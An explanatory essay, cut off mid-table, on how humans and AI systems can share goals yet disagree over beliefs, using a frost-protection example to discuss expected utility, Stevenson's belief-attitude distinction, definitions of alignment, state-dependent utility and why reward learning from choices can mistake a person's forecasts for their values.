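# When humans and AI agree on goals but disagree about how the world works

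## Sharing a goal while disagreeing about the facts

A person and an AI system can want the same outcome but favour different actions because they hold different beliefs about the current state of the world or the effects of their actions. For example, a fruit grower and an AI farm-management assistant may both want the blossom to survive the night, but if only the assistant expects frost, only the assistant will want to pay for protection. Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want, starts from the concern that a system's goals conflict with human ones. An observer might well mistake the disagreement over frost protection for such a conflict.

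In a belief disagreement, two parties assign different probabilities to facts or expect different consequences from the same action. In a value disagreement, they rank the same fully described outcomes differently. The outcomes must be fully described because people who seem to want different things are often imagining different results. A party's world model is its beliefs about the present state of the world and what causes what.

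### Probability times value

Decision theory judges an action by its expected utility, which is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella scores 5 in any weather, getting wet scores 0, and a dry walk with free hands scores 10. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

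That advice reverses if the probability of rain drops to 0.4, because leaving the umbrella then scores 6. It also reverses if the probability stays at 0.6 but the walker's tastes change. In the encyclopedia's second version, carrying the umbrella scores 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry without it 8, so leaving it scores 4.4 against 4 for carrying it. The second walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order as the first and differs only in how far apart they are, so value disagreement has to cover differences of degree as well as of order.

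Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, write the same idea as a formula, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage:

ν(x) = Σ p(s) · u(x(s))

Here x is an action, s is a possible state of the world, and x(s) is the outcome of that action in that state. The probabilities p are the person's beliefs, and u is the person's "taste" for outcomes. The person prefers actions with a higher total, ν. Savage showed that choices fit this formula if they obey certain rules, one of which is that the worth of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. The encyclopedia's companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), calls expected utility theory the prevailing account of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it, none of which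 matters much in the orchard example: infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

Suppose the grower and the assistant both count a frozen crop as a loss of 100. Protection costs 10 and always works.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | lose 10 | lose 10 |
| Do not protect | lose 100 | lose 0 |

The grower puts the chance of frost at 5%. The expected loss from doing nothing is then 5, less than the price of protection, so the grower leaves the crop alone. The assistant puts the chance at 25%, which makes the expected loss 25, and recommends protection. Protection is worth its price only when the chance of frost is above 10%. If the grower had said 12% and the assistant 60%, they would have disagreed by much more, but nobody would have noticed because both would have favored turning on the sprinklers.

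Suppose a neighbour agrees with the grower that the chance is 5%, but would lose the farm along with the crop and counts that loss as 500. The neighbour's expected loss is also 25, so the neighbour protects the crop. The neighbour makes the same choice as the assistant, but because of a different value rather than a different forecast. This suggests that choices alone don't show whether a disagreement is about values or forecasts.

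The example does not show who is right. A frost-free morning does not refute the assistant, because three out of four nights with a 25% chance of frost have none. It would take many nights to show whose estimates were better.

Being right about the facts can matter a lot even when nobody's goals are in question. Better frost forecasts, for example, improve fruit growers' beliefs without changing their goals. *Frost Forecasting and Monitoring*, a handbook chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports a study by Katz, Murphy and Winkler of orchards in Washington State's Yakima Valley. Compared with relying on climate records alone, the forecasts of the 1970s were worth 34% of the total value of production to apple growers, and perfect forecasts would have been worth 52%.

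### Where different beliefs come from

The simplest reason for such disagreement is that the human and the AI have different information. When the US National Weather Service still issued fruit-frost forecasts, it forecast temperatures for key stations, and growers adjusted them for their own land. According to FAO, a grower with a crop in a low spot might subtract 0.5 °C. A grower on a warm slope would add something. An assistant that reads only the station forecast doesn't know the grower's adjustment, and the grower may not have seen the forecast that came out an hour ago. In this case, each can tell the other what they know.

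Telling does less when the two have different priors, the probabilities a party starts from before it sees a given body of evidence. Say a clear, calm evening is three times as likely before a frost as before a frost-free night, and both parties see that the evening is clear and calm. If the assistant started at 10%, it should now be at 25%. If the grower started at about 1.7%, the grower should now be at 5%. Both have read the same sky and drawn the correct conclusion from it. (In practice a prior is often old information whose details its owner can no longer recite, so the line between these two sources is blurry.)

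People who agree about the chance of frost can still disagree about whether to protect against it if they have different causal models. The teaching notes in UC Davis' *FP005 Quick Answer* distinguish radiation frosts, the common kind, from advection frosts, in which wind carries cold air into an area. Advection frosts are rare in California's fruit regions and hard to protect against. A grower might accept the assistant's 25% chance of frost but expect an advection frost, and so give the sprinklers only a 30% chance of saving the crop. Protection would then cost 10 and leave an expected loss of 17.5, for a total of 27.5, compared with 25 for doing nothing. With these numbers, protection is worth buying only if its chance of working is above 40%. An assistant that asked only how likely frost is would find that the grower agreed with it, and could not explain why the grower refused protection.

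Humans and AI may also use different concepts to describe the same situation. Growers use "frost" and "freeze" interchangeably, but as *Spring Cold Injury to Winegrapes and Protection* (2017) explains, in meteorology a frost happens when heat radiates away under clear skies and calm winds, and a freeze happens when wind carries heat away. A grower might ask whether there will be a frost tonight, meaning "will it get cold enough to kill my buds?" An assistant that uses the narrower sense could truthfully answer "no" a few hours before a freeze, even if it and the grower agree on every thermometer reading.

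*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Galileo and Pope Urban VIII, who disagreed about whether the Sun or the Earth was the centre of the universe. Early versions of the two models made very similar predictions about where planets would appear in the sky, and anyone who compared only their predictions of eclipses would have concluded that the two men agreed. The paper calls this difference in representation "misalignment", a word that usually means something else in AI safety.

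Humans and AI can also hold different beliefs about each other, and these beliefs affect how each side interprets everything the other does. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting a human judge's feedback by modelling what the judge believes the AI system did. Suppose a grower gives the assistant a bad rating for leaving the sprinklers off, when it actually ran them from two until five in the morning. The rating reflects the grower's belief about the assistant more than any preference about the crop. Trust has a similar effect. Oktar and colleagues describe two people who hear the same source, one believing that it tends to be right and the other that it tends to be wrong. Their opinions move in opposite directions, and more testimony drives them further apart. If the grower believes the assistant's warnings tend to be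 wrong, each new warning will make the grower more confident of a mild night.

These sources of disagreement overlap, and a real argument often involves several, but sorting them is useful because they call for different remedies. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) pairs disputed facts with data collection, divergent beliefs about causes with critical tests, differing definitions with translation, and disagreements about values with negotiation or reframing.

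### Belief and attitude

The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson drew the underlying distinction while trying to explain what people are doing when they argue about ethics. *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) separated "disagreement in belief", where one person believes something and another disbelieves it, from "disagreement in interest", where one favours a thing, the other opposes it, and neither is content to leave the matter there. Stevenson's 1944 book *Ethics and Language* called the second kind "disagreement in attitude", the term still used.

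Stevenson gives the example of a couple deciding how to spend the evening. A wants to go to the cinema and B to the symphony. A mentions that Garbo is on at the Bijou, and B replies that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Each offers a fact in the hope of changing what the other wants, and this may work, because disagreement in interest can grow out of disagreement in belief. But it can also have other causes, and then evidence can't settle it. Stevenson wrote that two people might learn every consequence of a public dole and still disagree because one is sympathetic and the other cold, or because one is poor and the other rich.

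These terms can mislead when applied to AI, because attitudes in Stevenson's sense can be toward anything, including an action. The grower is against running the sprinklers and the assistant is for it, so by Stevenson's test they disagree in attitude, even though they value every outcome identically. Value disagreement, as defined above, is narrower. It includes only the disagreement that remains once both sides have the same full description of the outcomes, as in the case of the dole.

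The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes a case from Stevenson's 1944 book that shows how hard it is to tell beliefs and attitudes apart from behaviour. A chess expert opens weakly against a novice, and the move would be the same whether the expert thought it was strong or was being kind to the opponent. The entry also stresses the difference between disagreement in attitude and disagreement *about* attitudes. If the assistant thinks the grower would gladly pay 10 to sleep soundly, and the grower would not, the assistant has a false belief about the grower's preference.

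Stevenson thought that moral disputes nearly always mix disagreement about goals with disagreement about facts. A union and a company in a wage dispute want different things, and they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. Settling those facts might or might not end the dispute. The dispute can also end before the facts are settled, if both sides decide that no answer would change what they want done.

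Koçak and colleagues estimated the mix of factual and value disagreements in public arguments about AI. They used an ensemble of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, paired optimists with pessimists, and classified the root points on which each pair disagreed. On whether AI threatens human existence, 40.1% of the root points were causal beliefs, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% current facts and 11.1% evaluations. On jobs, 47.8% were forecasts and 6.7% evaluations. Values and definitions played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, where speakers differed over what counts as genuine human connection.

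Two people could disagree about both causal and evaluative questions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about two causal questions, whether the gains will concentrate and whether the displacement will correct itself. They also disagree about two evaluative ones, whether the change is worth the harm to social stability and whether it calls for urgent policy.

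These figures may undercount conflicts of value, because speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated and the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues respond that opposing experts who spent months in direct discussion also differed mainly over causes and forecasts. The evidence also comes from people arguing with people, so it makes it plausible that disagreements like the one in the frost example are common, but it doesn't show how often they occur between people and AI systems.

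### Is a mistaken assistant misaligned?

If the grower's 5% estimate is correct, the assistant keeps recommending protection that costs 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5, even though it has exactly the same goal as the grower. Researchers disagree about whether to call this an alignment failure.

Under the best-known narrow definition of alignment, a factual disagreement between a human and an AI is not an alignment failure. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motives, so an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, or fail to foresee a side effect because it does not know enough about the world. Teaching it more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned AI can even be wrong about what the person wants. Christiano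 counts an AI as aligned if it buys apples for someone who prefers oranges because it thinks the person likes apples. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment".

Christiano granted that a broader definition of alignment would be defensible. Others do use one, in which alignment is the whole task of building advanced AI that produces good outcomes. Under that definition, an assistant that steadily wastes the grower's money has an alignment defect, whatever it was trying to do. Critics of the narrow definition also object that it classifies urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values or protecting those values from manipulation, as problems of competence, which makes them look less pressing. Christiano chose the narrow definition partly for practical reasons, because the problems it excludes seemed less urgent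 and likely to need quite different techniques.

A third position treats beliefs as central. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) defines alignment as making different world models "mutually processable" without forcing them into early agreement, and treats fitting an AI to a model of human preferences as only part of alignment. Some researchers go further and argue that shared goals give little protection if the AI forms its beliefs badly, because an agent with a faulty world model can settle into harmful behaviour that no adjustment of its rewards will change. The frost example gives this some support. An assistant that believes every cold night would kill the crop will protect it every time, so it will never see an unprotected crop survive.

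Calling an assistant "misaligned" affects what people do next. A developer who describes the wasted frost protection this way may start adjusting the assistant's goals, when the fault lies in its forecasts and the remedy is better weather data. Regular errors are a poor guide to whether the goals are at fault. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) asks whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by acting incoherently, and breaks errors down into a systematic part and a random part. But an assistant with the right goal also errs systematically if it overestimates frost every night.

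The choice also affects how reassuring the word "aligned" should be. Benavoli and colleagues prove conditions under which an AI that is learning a person's preferences will leave decisions to that person. In reply to an objection by Garber and colleagues, they concede that this guarantee weakens when the AI and the person hold different beliefs about the state of the world. Even if the AI and the person have the same tastes u, different probabilities p lead them to different totals ν and so to different decisions. An assistant can therefore satisfy Christiano's definition and still not be covered by the guarantee.

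The case is harder if the grower is mistaken. Suppose the true chance of frost is 25% and the grower tells the assistant to leave the sprinklers off. Judged by outcomes, obeying is probably a failure. Under Christiano's definition, the answer depends on whether "what H wants" refers to the instruction or to the crop it was meant to serve, and Christiano admits that this phrase is even more troublesome than "trying". Philosophers use "informed preference" for what a person would want if they had the relevant true beliefs. The grower's informed preference is to protect the crop. No definition of alignment settles the separate question of whether an assistant may act on that preference against the grower's instruction.

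The narrow definition seems more useful for the frost example because it distinguishes a wrong forecast from a wrong goal. But even if an AI meets that definition, the crop could still be lost if its forecast is wrong.

### Learning what people want from what they prefer

In machine learning, the counterpart to the tastes u in Savage's formula is the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to states or outcomes to represent what a person wants. The Berkeley researcher Anca Dragan recalls in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that researchers once proceeded as if they could simply write down a good reward function. They later turned to learning it from human feedback. Reward learning means estimating a person's reward function from choices, ratings, comparisons or demonstrations.

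For chatbots, the usual evidence is the preference comparison. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a human evaluator picks the better one. Developers use many of these picks to train a second system, called a reward model, to predict which answers evaluators will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well on the reward model.

Evaluators make mistakes, so the method needs an assumption about error. Benavoli and colleagues use the standard assumption that the evaluator perceives the worth of each option with some random noise and picks whichever seems better. If the two options are equally good, the evaluator is equally likely to pick either. If the gap between them is as large as the typical noise in judging one of them, the evaluator picks the better option about 76% of the time. Training uses the picks to estimate the gaps. The evaluator normally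 has to choose one answer and can't say that the two are incomparable, and Benavoli and colleagues show that such forced choices can make a reasonable person look erratic.

The comparisons reveal the total, ν, rather than u. Given one answer that recommends protecting the crop and another that recommends leaving it unprotected, the grower picks the second, and the reward model learns to score it higher. That score reflects the grower's 5% estimate as much as the grower's wish to keep the crop. Benavoli and colleagues deliberately learn ν as a whole because they do not want to assume that beliefs and tastes can be separated neatly. But a developer who treats the score as a record of what the grower values will also be applying the 5% estimate on nights when frost is far more likely.

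## Why choices alone do not show which kind of disagreement it is

Suppose a commercial grower puts the chance of frost at 5% and counts a frozen crop as a loss of 100, while a hobby grower puts the chance at 25% but counts a frozen crop as a loss of only 20. Without protection, both would lose an average of 5 by their own estimates (0.05 × 100 and 0.25 × 20). Both will therefore buy protection at any price below 5 and refuse it at any price above 5. If the protection worked only half the time, both would pay up to 2.5.

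When protection costs 10, the assistant recommends it based on a 25% forecast, and both growers refuse. The two refusals look the same to the assistant, but its disagreement with the commercial grower is purely about beliefs, while its disagreement with the hobby grower, who accepts its forecast completely, is purely about values.

Even a bet may not show whether the growers disagree about the chance of frost. A ticket that pays 10 if there is a frost is worth 0.5 to the commercial grower, who puts the chance at 5%. It is worth 2.5 to the hobby grower, who puts the chance at 25%, if money matters as much to the hobby grower after a frost as after a mild night. In that case, only the hobby grower should buy the ticket at a price of 1. But suppose a frost dampens the hobby grower's interest in everything. Compared with the commercial grower, the hobby grower feels every gain and loss, including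 money, a fifth as strongly after a frost and 19/15 times as strongly after a mild night. The ticket is then worth 0.25 × 10/5 = 0.5 to the hobby grower too. Paying 1 for it whatever the weather costs the hobby grower 0.25 × 1/5 + 0.75 × 19/15 = 1, the same as it costs the commercial grower. A hobby grower with these tastes will make the same choice as the commercial grower on every bet and every purchase.

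### Trading probability against value

The fractions 1/5 and 19/15 come from a general recipe. Let u(x(s), s) be the worth of action x's outcome in state s, so that the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another. Pick any positive number a(s) for each state, and change the person's probabilities p and utilities u as follows:

q(s) = a(s) · p(s) / A, where A = Σ a(s) · p(s)

w(x(s), s) = u(x(s), s) / a(s)

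Dividing by A makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When the new probabilities multiply the new utilities, a(s) cancels in every term:

Σ q(s) · w(x(s), s) = (1/A) · Σ p(s) · u(x(s), s) = ν(x) / A

A is the same for every action, so dividing by it cannot change which action has the highest total and is therefore chosen. For the two growers, a is 5 for frost and 15/19 for no frost, which turns a 5% chance of frost into 25% and makes A equal to 1.

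Since the numbers a(s) can be chosen freely, the recipe can produce almost any belief. A grower who will pay up to 5 for protection may think frost has a 1% chance and dread it, or think it has a 99% chance and hardly mind. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, concludes that choices support only one firm inference about probabilities. If an event affects what someone chooses, that person gives it a probability above zero.

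A similar problem arises in practice even when the equivalence is not exact. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies a statistical method to language models' decisions, fixes the zero and the unit of the utility scale in advance. Choices under uncertainty can still give precise estimates of expected utilities but little information for separating the beliefs from the utilities that produce them.

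### How Savage got unique probabilities

Savage's theory can derive a single set of probabilities from a person's choices because it assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world.

Suppose a grower can choose between winning 100 if there is a frost and winning 100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If the prize is worth the same to the grower either way, the choice depends only on which event seems more likely. Changing the share of red balls until the grower has no preference then gives the grower's probability of frost. If the grower has no preference when five balls in a hundred are red, that probability is 5%.

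Savage wrote rules that choices must obey for this to work. One requires that a person who prefers one prize to another still prefers it when they would receive it only if a particular event that matters to them occurs. Another requires that a person's bets rank events in the same order whatever the stakes. These rules exclude some, but not all, cases in which the worth of a prize depends on the state.

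The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty with Savage in a letter, later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Their correspondence led to the case of Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Smith is a surgeon who thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. His wife wants to know his expert opinion before she decides, so she asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets.

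Suppose Smith would become more cautious about money if widowed, so that an amount x would be worth only √x to him. He thinks his wife has a 50% chance of dying. With 100 at stake, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and in which she survives, worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, than on her death, worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. With 9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death, worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, than on the other event, worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. His preference reverses when the stakes change, which breaks the rule about stakes, so an attentive observer would see that something was wrong.

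But suppose that if his wife died, Smith would simply be downhearted and enjoy any amount of money half as much. He gives her an even chance of surviving, so a bet on her survival is worth twice as much to him as a bet on her death for the same stake, whatever its size. His choices obey all of Savage's rules, yet the method puts his probability of her survival at two-thirds instead of one half. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the method would put that probability at one, as if he thought she could not die.

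If a person's choices follow Savage's rules, one can describe them as if prizes were worth the same in every state, but that description may not be true. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls the assumption of equal worth a "convention" that the rules do not imply.

### Two currencies, two beliefs

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane published an example in 1990 in which the convention gives the same person two different beliefs. Baccelli retells it with two currencies, here dollars and pounds. A pound will be worth one dollar if a certain event happens and two dollars if it does not.

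Suppose someone for whom twice the money is always twice as good has no preference between winning $100 if an event happens and winning $100 if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to this person in both cases concludes that they think the event has a probability of one half.

Another observer offers the same person bets in pounds. £100 is worth $100 if the event happens and $200 if it doesn't, so the person now prefers to bet against the event. An observer who assumes that a pound is worth the same either way concludes that the person gives the event a probability of one third.

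The person has not changed their mind between the two interviews. The exchange rate differs between states, so dollars and pounds cannot both have the same value in every state, and the person's choices do not show which currency to treat as constant in value. I find this more troubling for the convention than Smith's case, because the person is neither grieving nor eccentric.

### What would settle it

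Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs evidence beyond choices. This follows almost at once in the case of the downhearted Smith, because the true account and Savage's account predict the same choice in every situation, so no further choice can favour one of them. The argument is less certain for people whose taste for money changes drastically from one state to another. Their bets seem to have too little in common for an observer to compare them across states.

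Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a method that does work. It asks Smith to compare "$50 and the operation has succeeded" with "$100 and the operation has failed", and then to compare lotteries over such outcomes with stated odds. Because the odds are given, his answers reflect only what he values, not his own forecast. Dividing those values out of his ordinary choices leaves his probabilities. But nobody can offer Smith a real choice between his wife having lived and having died, so he can only report which he prefers. This is a problem for economists who want to work from observed behaviour alone. It should matter less to an assistant, which can ask the grower questions that show which kind of disagreement they have.

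Baccelli's later paper narrows the claim. If the value of a prize does not also depend on the action that brings it, choices can sometimes identify the beliefs of people who do not maximise expected utility. Under the same assumption, choices still cannot identify the beliefs of people who do maximise it, as both growers do, unless they can influence the event in question.

### Is the assumption harmless?

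Some decision theorists have replied that there is no real problem. In their view, as *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes it, treating prizes as equally valuable in every state is a normalisation, a convenient way to separate probability from value. The resulting probabilities may differ from what the person believes, but they predict the person's choices just as well. Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious, but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

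The reply is correct about prediction as long as beliefs stay put. Tsakas objects that people often want to know a belief for some other purpose. An investor asks a property expert about future house prices to decide what to buy, and has no interest in predicting whether the expert will buy a house. (Tsakas's own remedy is to take bets on a related event in which the person has no stake.)

An assistant has another reason to reject the normalisation, because the assistant may change the beliefs it is trying to infer. Suppose the true chance of frost is 25%, and the assistant convinces every grower of this. The table adds a third grower, who initially puts the chance of frost at 50% and would lose only 10.

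| Initial chance of frost | Loss if the crop freezes | Expected loss at first | Expected loss at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| 25% | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

At a price of 10, all three growers refuse protection before the forecast. After it, the commercial grower buys protection and the other two still refuse. At a price of 4, all three buy before the forecast, and the grower who had overestimated the chance of frost stops buying after it. An assistant that had settled on the wrong row would have predicted every decision before the forecast correctly but would get the next one wrong.

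It would also give bad help. If it mistook the commercial grower for the hobby grower, it would not mention the forecast, and the commercial grower would keep risking a crop worth 100 to save 10. If it made the opposite mistake, it might keep explaining the danger of frost to the hobby grower, who already understands it.

The assistant could give the grower the forecast and watch what they do, but that helps only if it knows how much the grower believes the forecast. A grower who still refuses protection may be the hobby grower, or the commercial grower who thinks the forecast is wrong.

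### When the person may also reason badly

Both growers choose sensibly given what they believe and value. Real people also forget things, plan poorly and misjudge risks in regular ways, so an observer has more possible explanations for their choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that an observer who assumes nothing about how well a person reasons cannot determine that person's preferences from their choices, even by favoring simpler explanations.

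They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs, so the commercial grower's 5% is part of it. The observer sees only the policy, meaning what the person does in each situation, and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, and they call it trivial. For anything a person does, we can define a planner that produces that behaviour no matter what reward function it receives, so any reward function fits. The grower who leaves the sprinklers off might want the crop to live, want it to die or care only about the colour of the barn.

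An obvious response is that such planners are silly and that one should prefer simpler explanations. This is Occam's razor, and the more surprising part of the paper shows that it does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that together reproduce the policy must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code are enough to turn the policy into an explanation that no one would accept:

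- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants only to perform each action that they in fact perform, and performs it.
- The person wants to avoid each of those actions, and always does what they want least.

All three are close to the shortest explanation possible. Whatever the correct explanation is, it also has a mirror image, which reverses the person's reward function and uses a planner that reverses any reward function before acting on it. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a grower who wants to save the crop from one who wants to destroy it and gets every decision backwards.

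These results hold for any programming language in which the few operations involved are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones, which would mean that Occam's razor favours the wrong answer. They point out that a full account of someone's biases would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument is plausible, but the mirror image is a problem even if the argument fails.

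More observation does not help, because the observer in the theorem already knows the person's complete policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post on the theorem, points out that if two theories make identical predictions, no evidence will ever change their relative probability.

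This differs from a more familiar ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal in one environment. An observer can often rule some of them out by watching the person act in other environments, but only if the person is known to be perfectly rational.

The theorem matters even though its examples are absurd. Nobody thinks that growers secretly hate their crops, but that judgement comes from what people already assume about one another, not from the growers' behaviour. Ruling out absurd explanations also does not distinguish the commercial grower from the hobby grower, since both are sensible.

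Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that falls between the two. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but either one explains her call when combined with the matching belief.

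Examining how Alice makes her decisions could help. If she were a computer program, her code might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was good, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was bad. An observer would still have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented that chance. The observer could also watch Alice play when she knew Bob's hand, but would still have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

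### Assumptions that fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients "normative assumptions". They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of them, since they judge one another's motives every day and often agree.

The usual assumption in reward learning, that people choose the better option apart from random error, is one of these. It rules out the mirror image, because the errors of a person who got everything backwards would not be random. But it does not hold for people who repeatedly make the same mistake. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward function is wrong.

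Other assumptions fix either the beliefs or the values so that the rest can be inferred. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's probabilities match the true ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if this is false, the estimated rewards can be wrong even though the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly, and its predictions can fail when circumstances change. For the commercial grower, the assumption would set the chance of frost at 25% and lead to an inferred loss of 20, the same belief and loss as the hobby grower's.

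Assuming the values instead would work better here. An assistant that assumed the loss was 100 would correctly infer that the commercial grower puts the chance at 5%, but would wrongly infer the same for the hobby grower. This approach is safest when there is little doubt about what people want. Researchers have used it to estimate what professional tennis players believe about the effect of serving in different directions. They could reasonably assume that the players want to win, but an assistant has much less basis for assuming how much a grower would mind losing a crop.

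## How a person's predictions get learned as their goals

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes by watching her choices. She chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike the taste and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

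If Alice eats vegetables for her health, health is a terminal goal, something she wants for itself, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, something she wants because she believes it leads to something else. If she found out that vegetables didn't improve her health, she would stop eating them but still want to be healthy. An assistant that had learned eating vegetables as a terminal goal would keep serving them to her.

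### What happens after the clip ends

The growers' decisions about frost each concerned a single night. Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents deal with behaviour that goes on for many steps, so they often show a person two short clips, called segments, and ask which is better. Each segment passes through a series of states, from s_0 to its last state, s_T. Under the usual model, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a segment's score is the sum of the rewards in it. The person picks segment h over segment h′ with probability

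P(h over h′) = σ( Σ r(s_t) − Σ r(s′_t) )

Here r is the person's reward function, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. If one segment scores 1 point higher than the other, the person picks it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95% of the time. The learning program looks for the reward function that makes the person's picks most probable.

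This score doesn't depend on what the person expects to happen after the segment ends. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure, when neither segment gets there. The sum-of-rewards model oddly implies that the person doesn't care whether the robot is heading towards the treasure or away from it. Similarly, a chess player whose only goal is to win would judge a few moves mainly by the position they lead to, but under this model the moves earn no reward unless they end the game.

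Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore add a term for the future:

P(h over h′) = σ( [Σ r(s_t) + V(s_T)] − [Σ r(s′_t) + V(s′_T)] )

V(s_T) is the anticipated reward of the segment's last state, meaning the reward the person expects from that state onward. The technical literature calls this the state's value. The sums now stop one state earlier because V already includes the last state's reward. V depends on the person's world model and can be wrong.

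Suppose the taste of ice cream is worth 2 to Alice and the taste of vegetables is worth −1, but she expects the vegetables to bring her 5 in better health later. Her scores are 2 for ice cream and 4 for vegetables, so she picks vegetables 88% of the time. A program that uses the sum-of-rewards model will infer that eating vegetables is in itself worth 2 more to her than eating ice cream, when it is actually worth 3 less.

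Now suppose Alice is wrong about nutrition, and the health benefit of the vegetables is worth only 1 to her. Then ice cream was the better choice by her own standards. An assistant that knew the true figure could have told her so, but only if it also knew she was eating the vegetables for her health.

Most published methods still use the sum-of-rewards model, according to *SP3O* (2026), which proposes another way of counting what follows a segment.

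### Anticipated reward under another name

Marklund and colleagues prove what happens when a person takes the future into account but the learning program is built as if they don't. Their proof starts with the simplest comparisons, between two one-step segments that begin in the same state, s_0, and end in different states, s_1 and s_1′.

The person compares r(s_0) + V(s_1) with r(s_0) + V(s_1′). The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so the choice depends only on V(s_1) − V(s_1′). The program explains the same choice with a learned reward function, r̂, in which the starting state also cancels, leaving r̂(s_1) − r̂(s_1′). Given unlimited data, the program can match the person's choice probabilities exactly. Each probability corresponds to only one gap in scores, so the two differences must be equal:

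r̂(s_1) − r̂(s_1′) = V(s_1) − V(s_1′)

If a chain of such comparisons links every state to every other, r̂ equals V everywhere, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour scores best. The "reward function" the program has learned is then the person's anticipated reward.

Longer segments contain more of the actual reward, so the program learns a mixture of the two. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation. In their definition, r̂ conflates reward and anticipated reward if

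c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V

for some positive number c, any number k, and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k allow for a change of scale or starting point. β is the degree of conflation, and it is 1 in the one-step case.

The V in this definition is the reward expected by someone who understands the environment perfectly and assumes the best possible behaviour from then on. The problem that follows can therefore arise even if the person isn't wrong about anything.

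Conflation can go badly wrong, as Marklund and colleagues show with a small example. It may sound harmless because an agent rewarded for every state a person thinks promising might be expected to work towards the goal much as the person would. Designers often reward progress on purpose, because an agent learns faster when it doesn't have to wait until the end for its first reward.

### Stuck at the means

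The example has three states, and in each the agent can move or stay. The paper doesn't specify two of the numbers. Here the reward for the goal is 20, and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1 in 100 chance of success.

| State | True reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 1% chance of reaching the means | Remains there |
| Means | −1 | Reaches the goal | Remains there |
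| Goal | 20 | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

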